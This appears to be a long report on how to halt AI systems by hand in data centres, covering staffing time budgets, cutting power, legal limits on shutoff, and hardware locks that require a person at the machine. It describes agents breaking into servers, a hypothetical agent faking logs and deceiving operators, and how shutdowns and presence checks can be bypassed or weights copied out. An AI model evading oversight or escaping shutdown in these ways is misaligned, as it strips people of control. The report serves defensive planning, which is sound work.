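Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, traces the loss to a technician who had not copied new code to one of eight servers. The old code on that server did not register when customer orders had been filled, so it kept sending more orders and made over four million trades from 212 customer orders.

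Senior staff saw unusual positions piling up as soon as the market opened, but they couldn't tell where the positions were coming from, and Knight had no procedure for halting the system when it malfunctioned. The firm stayed connected to the markets while its engineers looked for the fault. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.

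The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so a team that took the full 30 minutes allowed by OpenAI's rule would have lost about $300 million before pausing. Automated systems can evidently do enormous damage in the time it takes to hold a meeting. But the figure is a poor guide to how much damage a runaway AI would do, and Knight's software was much easier to stop because it could not move to another machine or find another route to the market.

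Difficulty getting to the machines slowed the recovery of Facebook, now Meta, from an outage on 4 October 2021 (Facebook, 2021). During routine maintenance, engineers issued a command that disconnected all of the company's data centres from one another and from the internet. A tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. Both the normal network and the separate route for managing equipment were down, so the company sent engineers to the sites. The buildings were hard to get into, and the equipment inside was "designed to be difficult to modify even when you have physical access". Setting up secure access for the engineers took extra time.

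Facebook's outage lasted about seven hours, and staff were locked out of their offices because the door system relied on Facebook's own login, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work*. Facebook did not publish how much of that time staff spent getting in, so the delay from entry alone is unknown. The case does show that the remote route and the service can fail together, and that the usefulness of a local control then depends on how easily staff can reach it. An AI data centre would have the same problem if its doors depended on the network that staff had just unplugged.

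Facebook's engineers, however, were restoring services that were already down, not trying to stop anything. They did this gradually because a sudden surge in power use could have caused new failures. Facebook concluded that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. That seems reasonable for restarting a social network, but it would be a poor argument for taking longer to halt an agent that is attacking a hospital.

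The CrowdStrike failure shows that the action itself can become the slow part of a response. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the security company released a software update on 18 July 2024 that began disrupting computers worldwide. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* gives Microsoft's estimate that the update hit 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. CrowdStrike gave the same estimate, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. The first fix was to start each machine in safe mode, a minimal state used for repairs, and delete the faulty file. On many machines, a person had to do this at the keyboard. Microsoft and CrowdStrike worked on an automated fix, and Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help.

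At ten minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take 1.4 million hours. An AI operator's servers are less scattered, standing together in a few buildings, but the time spent at each one still adds up. A technician who needs two minutes at each rack will take nearly seven hours to get through 200 racks. Where possible, an operation that requires presence should require it once for a whole group of machines.

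CrowdStrike's update also shows that remote changes to low-level software can break millions of machines at once. Requiring someone on site to install the update would have slowed its spread, and the first few crashes might have persuaded everyone else to wait, though the requirement itself would not have revealed the fault.

### A time budget for three staffing models

Suppose a company wants to halt an agent in one group of racks. It could rely on remote operators, keep technicians on site day and night, or have technicians on call an hour away. The 30 minutes for detection and the 30 minutes for verification and decision follow OpenAI's targets. The other figures are illustrative.

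| Minutes | Remote operators | On site day and night | On call an hour away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Verification | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Decision | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Travel | 0 | 5 | 60 |
| Entry | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Action | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Confirmation | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Alert to halt, if staff wait for the order | 33 | 45 | 110 |
| Alert to halt, if staff set off at the alert | 32 | 35 | 80 |

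On-site technicians are only three minutes slower than remote operators if they walk to the racks while others investigate, but on-call technicians are 48 minutes slower. At the $10 million an hour assumed in the earlier halt example, these delays cost $0.5 million and $8 million. The agents in the July incident were fast enough to use such a delay. According to noze's figures, they carried out 7,677 actions on 11 July alone, or about 250 every 48 minutes, although Fortune (2026) reports that most of their actions in the attack as a whole achieved nothing.

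In that halt example, requiring presence was worthwhile only if it added less than 2.7 minutes. Even with technicians on site, the delay would be slightly longer than that, and their wages would be a further expense. A week has 168 hours, so filling a single post around the clock takes about five people. On-site technicians are still worth having as a second way to stop the system, because the remote route may fail, as Facebook's did.

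The figures for entry and action are the least reliable. If getting into the building takes two hours instead of 15 minutes, the on-call technician needs more than three hours from the alert. A company can check both figures by sending someone to the building unannounced at three in the morning.

### When the extra delay makes no difference

If L(t) is the loss that has built up by time t, delaying a halt from time T to T + d adds a loss of L(T + d) − L(T). When damage accumulates steadily, an extra hour adds the same loss whether the company took a minute or a week to notice the problem, although after a week it is a smaller share of the total. The extra delay makes no difference only if the damage is finished by T or would not begin until after T + d.

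The next table uses the real events as a rough test. Time runs from an alert that arrived or could have arrived, and each staffing model follows the 30-minute rule, with technicians setting off at once.

| Starting point | What happened next | Minutes later | Remote (32) | On site (35) | On call (80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's data first exposed | Stolen credentials on the message board | 26 | Too late | Too late | Too late |
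| Knight's market open | Bad orders stopped | 45 | Saves 13 minutes | Saves 10 minutes | Saves nothing |
| Knight's first warning email | Market opened | 89 | In time | In time | In time |
| OpenAI's alert of 19 July | Agents read 956 secrets | 160 | In time | In time | In time |
| Hugging Face's data first exposed | First command on its servers | 689 | In time | In time | In time |

Distance mattered only in the second row. In the first row, checking the alert took longer than the agents needed, so even an operator at a desk would have been too slow and only an automatic halt could have worked. In the last three rows, a technician an hour away would have been quick enough if somebody had recognised the warning and acted on it. A technician that far away would likewise have been quick enough to respond to the page that OpenAI thinks its new monitors would have sent more than a day before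 the breach.

None of the three staffing models would have helped in the attack on Hugging Face, because the first alert that led OpenAI to stop the test came six days after the attack had ended. A company in that position should pay for monitors and develop rules for deciding before it pays for a night shift. Once detection takes minutes, the drive to the data centre may become the longest part of the response, and staffing would then be worth revisiting.

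The six operations in the earlier table differ in how much of this delay they can bear.

| Operation | Remote operators | On site day and night | On call an hour away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a system or withdraw its permissions | Best, with automatic halts for the fastest harm | Good, and needed if the remote route fails | Only for harm that builds up over hours |
| Restore approved weights or instructions | Best | Good if one visit covers all the machines | Too slow for a busy public service |
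| Restart after an emergency stop | Fast, but an intruder could do it too | Good | Good if customers can wait |
| Load new weights or grant new permissions | Suitable for frequent changes, with a second reviewer | Good for rare changes | Good for rare, planned changes |
| Switch off monitoring | Too easy to misuse | Good | Good |
| Update firmware | Fast, but one bad update can reach every machine | Good | Good, except for flaws that intruders are already using |

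Restarting can usually be delayed the longest, at least after a real emergency, because the investigation takes much longer than the drive to the site. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the July incident, and in mid-August many jobs involving Astra were still waiting for safer environments. An hour's trip to release a switch would not have noticeably lengthened the delay.

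## Halting an AI system by hand at the data centre

A technician who reaches the machines in time still has to choose what to switch off, from a single program to the power to a whole hall. The times in the table are approximate and start when the technician reaches the right console, cable or switch.

| Action | What stops | How fast | What is lost | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the job from a local console | The model or agent program | Seconds to minutes | Unfinished requests, and training since the last checkpoint | The servers, the network and anything else the agent has started |
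| Unplug the network | Traffic in and out | Seconds per cable | Unfinished requests, and remote staff's view of the machines | The chips, and copies elsewhere |
| Open the breakers for a rack or hall | Every server on those circuits | Under a second, unless a second feed or a battery takes over | Everything in memory, and perhaps some damaged files | Other racks, and weights in storage elsewhere |
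| Press the emergency power-off | All computing equipment in the button's zone, often the cooling too | About a second | The same, for every customer in the zone | Other zones, emergency lighting, fire protection |

### Console and cables

Stopping the job from a console disrupts the data centre's other users the least, but it relies on software. The technician can plug a screen and keyboard into one server and end the program there. But a large model runs on many chips, so cancelling the whole job is usually quicker. The technician can do this from a terminal for the scheduler, the software that assigns work to servers, and should first set the scheduler not to start replacements.

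If an agent has taken control of a server, as agents did at OpenAI on 19 July, it may also have changed what the console displays, so a message that the job has ended is weak evidence. The technician may not be able to log in if the console checks passwords over a network that is down. A site can prepare for this by setting up a local emergency account and keeping its password in a safe.

A rack usually connects to several networks, and unplugging each one has a different effect. Unplugging the network that leads to users and the internet cuts the agent off from the outside but leaves its memory intact for investigators. A much faster network joins the chips to one another. Unplugging it separates the parts of a model that runs on several servers, but each server stays online. Unplugging the management network stops an intruder from switching the rack back on remotely, but it also stops engineers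 elsewhere from seeing what the rack is doing. A rack can have dozens of cables, so it may be quicker to unplug the few fibre lines that enter the hall.

Unplugging the outside lines is usually the best first step. It ends most of the harm to outsiders within seconds and destroys no evidence, and the technician can plug the lines back in if it was a false alarm. But the agent can still attack other machines inside the building or delete its own logs, so the technician should then stop the job or cut the power. Programs the agent has left on other companies' computers, like the script on Hugging Face's servers, will also keep running.

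### From the grid to the rack

Cutting the power relies on the least software, but data centres are designed to prevent power loss. Electricity from the grid passes through transformers and heavy switches, then through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), and reaches the racks through smaller breakers. The UPS takes over the moment the grid fails. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a US government catalogue published by NIST, notes that a UPS may store energy in batteries, supercapacitors or flywheels. This energy lasts a fairly short time, but long enough to start a generator or shut the system down properly. Generators can then run for as long as the site has fuel.

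*Incident Review*, published by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes large central UPS units of 2 to 5 megawatts (MW) and small ones of 3 to 4 kilowatts inside the racks. The difference matters when switching off a rack, because opening a breaker does not stop machines that have another power source on their side of it, such as a UPS in the rack.

| Where someone cuts the power | What happens to the servers |
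|---|---|
| The grid line into the site | The UPS takes over, generators start, and the servers run until the fuel is gone |
| Between the generators and the central UPS | The servers run for some minutes on stored energy |
| Between the central UPS and the racks | The servers stop at once, unless the racks have their own batteries |
| Inside the rack, after its batteries | The servers stop at once |

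Many data centres also bring power to each rack along two separate paths. NIST lists this as an optional addition to its control on power cabling, so that electricity continues to flow if one cable is cut or damaged. A technician who opens only one breaker therefore leaves the rack running on the other path. The breakers for both paths should carry the same label, and the technician should check that the rack's fans have stopped.

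Cutting the power destroys whatever is in memory. For a training run, the average loss is half the time between checkpoints multiplied by the number of chips and the price of a chip-hour. With hourly checkpoints and an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, 10,000 chips would lose $15,000 of work and 500,000 chips would lose $750,000. An agent doing $10 million of damage an hour, as in the earlier halt example, would exceed the first loss in about five seconds and the second in about four and a half minutes. Waiting for a tidy shutdown is therefore rarely worth it, except perhaps at the very largest sites. Saving a fresh checkpoint also makes little sense when the model may be the cause of the trouble.

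An emergency power-off (EPO) is usually a button near the exit that opens the breakers for a whole room. It should cut the output of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) as well as the incoming supply, because cutting only the grid supply would start the generators. The designer therefore needs to trace the wiring of each button and find out whether the button also stops the cooling.

### What NIST requires of an emergency shutoff

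NIST's control PE-10 requires an organisation to be able to shut off power in an emergency to the systems or components it has named. The organisation must place the shutoff switches where authorised staff can easily reach them, and must protect the switches from unauthorised use. The control applies mainly to places with a concentration of equipment, such as data centres and server rooms.

PE-10 thus requires a sufficient local control, but it sets no time limit and does not specify whether the switch has to cut batteries and generators. It also has no equivalent of the ISO rule that a stop stays in effect until a person resets it. A company whose model runs on twelve racks could comply by naming only one of them and fitting a switch to it.

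FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, fills in one of the control's blanks by placing the switches near more than one exit from the computing area, with labels and with covers against accidental use (Cloudaware, *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff (M)(H)*). This placement makes sense in a fire. An older wording of the control, in Open Security Architecture's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff*, calls for a way to cut power to faulty equipment "without endangering personnel by requiring them to approach the equipment". But an AI agent poses no danger to a technician standing beside the racks it runs on. If it occupies two racks out of 200, the most useful switches are at those racks, and the button by the exit is the fallback.

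The controls on either side of PE-10 in the catalogue have the opposite aim. PE-9 protects power equipment and cabling from damage, and PE-11 requires a UPS. But the organisation decides whether the UPS should allow an orderly shutdown, provide power until a long-term supply takes over, or both. Under the optional additions to PE-11, it also chooses whether the backup supply starts automatically or by hand.

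A company that worries about runaway agents could choose its backup power with shutdown in mind. In a hall that runs only internal tests, it could omit generators or install one that someone has to start in person. Cutting the grid supply would then stop the hall once the stored energy ran out. A hall that serves hospitals probably needs a generator that starts automatically, so its shutoff has to be between the backup supply and the racks.

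### When Virginia's data centres left the grid

Many data centres in Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of them, dropped off the grid together on 10 July 2024, after a lightning protection device failed on a high-voltage line at about seven in the evening. NERC found that automatic equipment kept trying to bring the line back, which produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted no more than 66 milliseconds, but voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of its normal level.

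Many of the data centres used a control that counts voltage dips. After three within a minute, it typically moves the site onto backup power until someone manually switches it back. At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at once and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all from data centres that the utility had not disconnected.

When demand disappears, power stations briefly produce more than anyone is using, so the grid's frequency and voltage rise. The frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.047 and settled in about four minutes. Voltage peaked at 7% above normal, and operators switched equipment out of service to bring it down. Data Center Dynamics reported in a headline that Virginia had narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centres dropped off at once. NERC, however, did not describe either the frequency or the voltage as dangerous, though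 it warned that larger losses of demand could be worse.

A larger loss came on 22 July 2026. According to Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a conductor on another line pulled out of its sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made it overheat. Nearly 3,000 MW of data centre demand moved to backup power. This pushed up the voltage, which drove roughly another 1,000 MW off the grid about a minute later. PJM, which runs the grid in the region, puts the total at about 3,800 MW, the largest such event in its history. Total demand on its system fell by almost 4%. PJM's operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, when the rules allow 30, and the data centres returned to the grid within half an hour. PJM dates a third event, of about 1,500 MW, to February 2025.

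This evidence is reassuring for anyone deciding whether to halt a single AI site. The largest AI campuses draw roughly a gigawatt (1,000 MW), which is less than the grid lost on any of these occasions. The same loss would affect a smaller grid more, and halting every site in a region at once could cause a second wave like Virginia's in 2026. If the emergency allows a few minutes, the sites should shut down one after another, with the grid operator on the phone.

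Restarting needs more care than stopping, because there is time to do it properly. NERC warns that an uncontrolled return of large loads all at once could cause trouble, and recommends agreeing in advance how quickly they may return. This is another reason to require a separate decision to restart after a reset.

The Virginia events also show that a utility cannot confirm a halt by seeing demand fall to zero, because a hall running on its own generators draws no more from the grid than a hall that is off. In the 2026 event, one data centre even fed electricity back into the damaged line.

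### Why officials cannot simply cut the power

Colgan and colleagues, at Brown University, ask what would happen if the government wanted to turn off an AI and the companies involved did not or could not do it. Cutting grid power is the last of their six escalating responses. In their scenario, a firm runs an adapted, licensed model as an agent in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gets into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees.

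Each step could fail in turn. The agent feeds the firm false logs. It also creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list of what to revoke. A court order could force an unwilling data centre operator to act, but it would take time. Disconnecting the network by force would involve many private companies and legal powers that are ill-suited, untested or both. Cutting the grid supply might then only switch the data centre to its generators.

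A capable agent could cause several of these failures itself, by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, or by taking over the computers that would carry out the order. Treating the failures as independent would therefore understate the risk that they happen together. For example, six safeguards that each failed independently one time in ten would all fail together only once in a million times.

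The paper lists five ways a shutdown order can fail, including difficulty finding the hardware, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. For backup power, it cites two recent events in which data centres kept running after losing their grid connection. All three Virginia events were of this kind.

The main legal finding of Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) is that if an AI had to be stopped tomorrow by cutting its electricity, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". The article explains that grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, let alone because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. The realistic route is a court order, but that might not come at all, or might come only after the agent has copied itself elsewhere.

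The US government uses its emergency powers over electricity mainly to keep power flowing. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Department of Energy has used powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. Since a storm in January 2026, the department has also issued orders that let grid operators move data centres onto their own generators. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that in early July the grid operator PJM warned large users to be ready to switch within 15 minutes, but did not need them to. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports a further order in October. Moving a data centre onto its generators helps households during a heat wave but does not stop an AI agent running there.

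The authority to cut off a data centre's electricity is rarer. PJM has said that it lacks this authority, according to a Reuters report quoted on Slashdot. Texas is a partial exception. Under a law signed in June 2025, data centres there can lose power in a grid emergency, according to the Spokesman-Review. But the law is meant for electricity shortages, which an agent attacking hospitals would not cause.

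Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly brush legal obstacles aside in a civilisational emergency. Their argument concerns a moderately dangerous agent on hardware that people can identify, which is also where a hand-operated switch is most useful. A willing data centre operator can open its own breakers without waiting for a court, although it may fear a lawsuit from its customer. A contract that lets the operator stop a customer's racks in stated circumstances would remove much of that fear, and a technician could then act long before a judge did. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

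### Other customers in the same building

The agent in the Brown example shares its building with other companies. Pressing the emergency power-off would stop them too, while opening the breakers for the right racks would not. If being precise takes t hours longer, c is the agent's damage per hour, and H is the harm from stopping everyone else, the technician should press the button when

c · t > H

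If the agent causes $10 million of harm an hour and a wrongful halt causes $5 million (H), as assumed earlier, the button is the better choice when the precise method would take more than 30 minutes longer. At the earlier assumption of two minutes a rack, switching off two known racks takes four minutes, so the technician should use the breakers. If the agent could be in any of 200 racks, the technician should press the button. H could be far larger if one of the neighbours runs an ambulance service.

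A technician shouldn't have to do this sum during an emergency. Staff can do it in advance and post the result beside the switches, with a list of which customer uses which rack. Someone has to keep that list up to date on paper or on a separate computer, because an agent that controls the scheduler could falsify the scheduler's records. The list is harder to keep in a cloud data centre, since jobs move between servers and several customers may share one machine.

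### Copies on other hardware

Shutting down a model at one data centre does not stop copies running elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a copy are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. They also concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

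The speed of the data centre's outgoing connection limits how fast the weights can be sent out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights take up 805 gigabytes, or 6,440 gigabits. The table compares the time needed to send them with the earlier time budget, in which a halt came 32 minutes after the alert with remote operators, 35 minutes with technicians on site and 80 minutes with technicians on call. It assumes that copying starts at the same time as the alert.

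| Outgoing speed available to the agent | Time to send the weights | Who could halt it in time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | About 1 minute | Nobody |
| 10 gigabits a second | 11 minutes | Nobody |
| 1 gigabit a second | 1 hour 47 minutes | All three |
| 0.1 gigabits a second | About 18 hours | All three, with most of a day to spare |

A slow outgoing connection therefore gives a technician time to act. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a similar restriction to prevent developers from training a model across several sites. A group of, say, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside, which leaves enough capacity for text but not for such training. This limit would also slow the theft of weights, but that helps only if the operator notices in time. OpenAI's agents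 had been on the internet for eleven and a half days before the alert of 19 July, long enough for even the slowest connection in the table to have sent the weights fifteen times.

Many agents have no access to their own weights and reach the model only by sending it requests. Such an agent can almost instantly copy the small program that sends the requests, but the copy still depends on the original model. Halting the model therefore stops every copy, wherever it is, unless the model is also running in another data centre or the program can switch to a different model.

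If the weights have already escaped, somebody has to find the hardware running them. Barnett and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggest tracing a rogue AI through, for example, its internet address. In their optimistic scenario, it has reached only a few data centres that are easy to find and shut off. In the pessimistic one, many copies are running on personal computers or on a network of hijacked machines, and finding them all may be impossible.

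Hardware is easier to find if someone has tracked it from the start. Scher and Thiergart, also writing for MIRI, recommend tracking AI chips from the factory instead of trying to detect secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and the supply chain is easier to watch. Inspectors could count the chips at each site and install cameras to check that none leave. Barnett and colleagues consider shipment tracking and inspections technically ready, but not chips that report their own location. Chips that stop working unless someone renews their permission to run would reduce the need to find them.

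The remaining options against an AI that has spread widely are drastic. Barnett and colleagues mention shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and using large-scale cyberweapons, but they are unsure whether any of these would work. Gruetzemacher distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. For the latter, he recommends investing beforehand in making society's systems harder for an AI to attack.

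## Building hardware that refuses remote changes

Cutting the power stops an AI system, but while it is running, anyone with the right access can change it over the network. A lock against remote changes has to require a signal that a person at the machine can give and an intruder elsewhere can't. Computer makers have used several such signals for years, mostly to protect laptops and factory controllers, and some are much easier to fake than others.

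### How a machine can detect a person

An intruder who controls the software can forge any data that arrives over a network, so the stronger proofs of presence rely on an electrical connection that software cannot make or break. The simplest is a jumper, a small cap that joins two pins on a circuit board. Firmware usually sits in a memory chip with a write-protect pin. Once staff have set up the protection, the chip ignores commands to overwrite the protected area, even from an administrator with every password, as long as a jumper or switch holds that pin at the right voltage.

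| Proof of presence | What the machine detects | How a remote intruder could get past it | How long it stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper, screw or switch inside the case | A circuit that someone has opened or closed | Wait for someone to leave it unprotected | Until someone restores it |
| Key switch on the front panel | The position of the key | Wait for someone to leave the key in the wrong position | Until someone turns it back |
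| Button held during start-up | A long press as the machine starts | Use a remote device that can work the button | One session |
| Prompt on a local screen | A key press before the operating system loads | Send the key press through a remote console | Usually one operation |
| Password | The right characters | Steal the password | One session |

Some manufacturers wrongly accept a password as proof of physical presence. Jumpers are the hardest to fake, but people easily forget to reset them, which can leave a machine open to remote changes for months.

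None of these signals identifies the person. A jumper works the same whether a cleaner or an engineer moves it, so the lock also depends on who can get into the room, and ideally on a password or signature.

### A key press before the operating system loads

Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores cryptographic keys. Clearing the chip erases those keys, along with access to any data they encrypt, so the Trusted Computing Group, the industry group behind the chip, wanted a person to approve the operation at the machine. People originally did this in the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, but found its setup screens awkward. The group's *PC Client Physical Presence Interface Specification FAQ* (2007) describes a simpler method. The operating system prepares the request, and the person only has to press one key.

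Microsoft's *Trusted Execution Environment ACPI Profile*, which adapts the method for Windows, goes through the process in detail:

1. An administrator asks the operating system to clear the chip.
2. The operating system passes the request to the firmware and restarts the computer.
3. Before the operating system loads, the firmware finds the request and displays a warning.
4. A person at the machine presses one key to approve the request or another to reject it.
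5. If the person approves, the firmware clears the chip. The operating system then loads and asks the firmware what happened.

The restart makes the key press reliable evidence that someone is physically present. Malicious software running inside the operating system could imitate a key press or a click on a dialog box, but at step 4 the operating system isn't running yet.

The owner can also turn on a setting called NoPPIClear, which lets the operating system clear the chip in future without confirmation. Turning this setting on always requires a person's approval at the machine, but turning it off does not. An AI operator could treat monitoring in a similar way, letting staff anywhere turn it on but requiring someone at the hardware to turn it off. But a single approval removes the protection indefinitely, so an approval that expired after an hour would be safer.

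Microsoft also lets manufacturers permanently turn off the confirmation before shipping some computers that stay connected while asleep. The Trusted Computing Group notes in a December 2025 draft of its *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* that a TPM for PCs can comply without supporting physical presence. A buyer therefore can't assume that a machine with a TPM prompts anyone for approval.

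### Apple's power button

Macs with Apple's own chips use a button instead of a prompt to protect their security settings. Each installed operating system has its own security policy, which controls settings such as whether the Mac will load other companies' extensions to the core of the system. To weaken a policy significantly, the user has to shut the Mac down and hold the power button to start a separate recovery system. Apple requires this so that "malware can't trigger the signal, only a human with physical access can".

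How the Mac starts determines what its software may do afterwards. According to Apple, in a normal start, early start-up code records in a register that the Mac is loading macOS, and locks that record before handing over to the next stage. Software that receives a request to change the policy can then check both the start-up mode and the user's credentials. Because there are other ways into recovery, Apple uses a separate name, "One True recoveryOS", for the recovery mode that a person reaches by physically pressing and holding the button.

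The Mac then signs the new policy with a private key that exists only in its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor. The policy also includes a number that must match one in secure storage, so an intruder can't restore an old, weaker policy after the owner has tightened security.

This design is stronger than the TPM prompt because it requires both physical presence and a password. Malware can't hold the button even if it has stolen the password, and a thief at the machine would still need the password. If somebody wired a remotely controlled relay to the button, though, the design would be no stronger than the password alone.

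The protection against old policies needs adapting for AI, because staff sometimes have to restore an earlier version of a model quickly. An operator could let staff remotely restore earlier weights and instructions from an approved list, but refuse all older firmware and security settings, which may have known flaws.

### Write protection on Chromebooks

Google's ChromeOS laptops protect the firmware itself. Chromium's *Firmware / EC write protection*, part of the documentation for the open-source project behind ChromeOS, lists three methods that manufacturers have used:

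- A switch inside the case protects the chips that hold the firmware. To remove the protection, someone has to take the laptop apart and flip the switch.
- A screw connects two points on the circuit board, and the protection lasts as long as the screw is in place.
- A security chip called Cr50 keeps the protection on while the battery is connected. Someone can remove the protection by opening the case and unplugging the battery.

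Someone can also override the protection through the Cr50 chip without taking the laptop apart. By default, according to Chromium's *Google Security Chip (GSC) Case Closed Debugging (CCD)*, this works only after someone has "opened" the chip, which requires physical presence and wipes the TPM. The wipe is useful because the owner will probably notice that the stored keys are gone.

A newer chip, Ti50, also checks the firmware each time the laptop starts. If the read-only part of the firmware or the settings that define the protected area have changed, the main processor doesn't start. MrChromebox, an independent developer of replacement firmware, notes that unplugging the battery does not disable these checks. The start-up check can also catch changes that someone made while the write-protect switch was off, when the switch itself can't prevent them.

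Only part of a Chromebook's firmware is read-only. That part verifies the signature on the rest, which Google can update over the internet. Of the ideas in the three designs, this division is probably the most useful for a data centre, because it lets the operator keep a small piece of code behind a physical lock and still send out most updates remotely. However, repairing a flaw in the locked code requires a visit to every machine, so that code should be short and very thoroughly tested.

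NIST covers hardware write protection in SC-51, a control in the same catalogue as its emergency shutoff rule. The organisation must use hardware write protection for the firmware components it names. It must also have procedures for authorised people to switch the protection off by hand for an update and switch it back on before the system returns to operation. As with the emergency shutoff, an organisation could comply by naming one unimportant component. But the requirement to restore the protection is a good one, as a 2017 incident at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia showed.

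### The key at the petrochemical plant

The plant used Triconex safety controllers from the French company Schneider Electric. Such controllers are separate from the computers that run a plant, and they automatically shut the process down when they detect dangerous conditions, such as excessive pressure. Each one had a physical key on its front panel. Turning the key to "program" let engineers load new code from a workstation, and turning it to "run" was supposed to prevent anyone from reprogramming the controller. Reprogramming therefore required physical presence, as long as someone always turned the key back to "run" afterward.

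E&E News, which identifies the plant as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea, gives the fullest account. In June 2017 a controller shut down part of the plant for no apparent reason. Schneider Electric's specialists ran tests, took the controller to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual, so the plant restarted. At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems tripped, although the engineers on duty saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. This time investigators found that malware, which became known as Triton, had compromised at least six controllers. The plant stayed down for more than a week.

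The intruders got in over the network through a badly configured firewall, but they could overwrite only those controllers whose keys someone had left in the program position. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), an advisory from the US government's industrial security team, confirms that the malware needed the key in that position to install itself. Andrew Kling, Schneider Electric's director of cybersecurity, listed several mistakes by the plant, "probably most significantly" the position of the key, according to Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* (2018).

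Contrary to what that early article reported, the malware did exploit flaws in Schneider Electric's equipment. ICS-CERT later described two flaws in the controllers' firmware that investigators had found while studying the malware. The attack needed both these flaws and the lock to be open, so turning the key would apparently have been enough to keep this version of the malware out.

None of the official analyses explains why the keys were in the wrong position. One guess, from the podcast Darknet Diaries, is that engineers were lazy, since the walk from the control room to a controller took about ten minutes and they would have had to make it again to turn the key back. If that is right, the presence requirement failed partly because it was inconvenient. Staff who have to walk ten minutes for every routine change will eventually leave the lock open.

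Turning the keys back would not have helped once the malware was in place. *HatMan* (2019), a technical analysis by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that uses another name for the malware, found that a compromised controller carried out the intruders' commands regardless of the key's position. This suggests that the controller's firmware read the key's position and the key did not physically disconnect the memory, so changing the firmware was enough to bypass the key. A lock on an AI server should act directly on the chip it protects, with no software in between that an intruder could alter.

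CISA also found that the intruders had changed the firmware only in the controller's working memory, so a full reset would erase their changes. Write protection on a server likewise protects only the stored copy of the firmware. Intruders can still tamper with what is running until someone restarts the machine from that clean copy.

A bug in the malware saved the plant. Several controllers detected an anomaly and shut the process down safely, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). Otherwise the intruders would have had complete remote control of the safety system, and people could have died if the plant had then entered a dangerous state. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

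### Closing the lock again

ICS-CERT passes on Schneider Electric's advice to keep the controllers in locked cabinets, never leave them in the program position, and show operators an alarm whenever a key is in that position. The FBI adds that plants should treat each change of key position as a formal change and regularly audit the physical keys. An AI data centre could also compare the position of each lock with the maintenance schedule and page staff if a lock is open when no work is planned. A key that comes out only in the locked position would help too, because a technician would have to lock the machine before removing the key.

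Even a well-run lock is open some of the time. If technicians open it for an hour each month, it is open for 12 of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 0.14%. An intruder who tries at a random moment will almost certainly fail, so b in the earlier inequality (the share of wrongful commands that presence blocks) would be close to one. But if the intruder can wait for a year, they get twelve chances, and b could fall towards zero.

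Attackers can be this patient. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that the Triton group was in the plant's corporate network for at least a year before it reached the safety system. Technicians should therefore disconnect a machine from the network before they open its lock, install the update from a drive they have already checked, and reconnect the machine only after closing the lock.

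Requiring physical presence also doesn't verify what the technician is installing. The TPM prompt at least shows which operation the person is approving, but a write-protect switch, once flipped, allows whatever file comes next, so the machine should also verify that file's signature. Later Triconex controllers do this, but CISA didn't consider it much of an obstacle because the signing certificates were on the programming workstation, and an intruder who controlled it could use them.

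### When presence becomes a software signal

The TPM prompt and the power button are much weaker evidence that someone is present at a server than at a laptop. When an engineer in another city opens a console through the management controller, the server's firmware receives their key presses as if from a keyboard plugged into the machine. The engineer, or an intruder on the management network, can therefore approve a prompt meant for someone standing in front of the server. The controller can also operate the power, so a rule that requires holding a button would work only if the button had its own wire that the controller could not operate.

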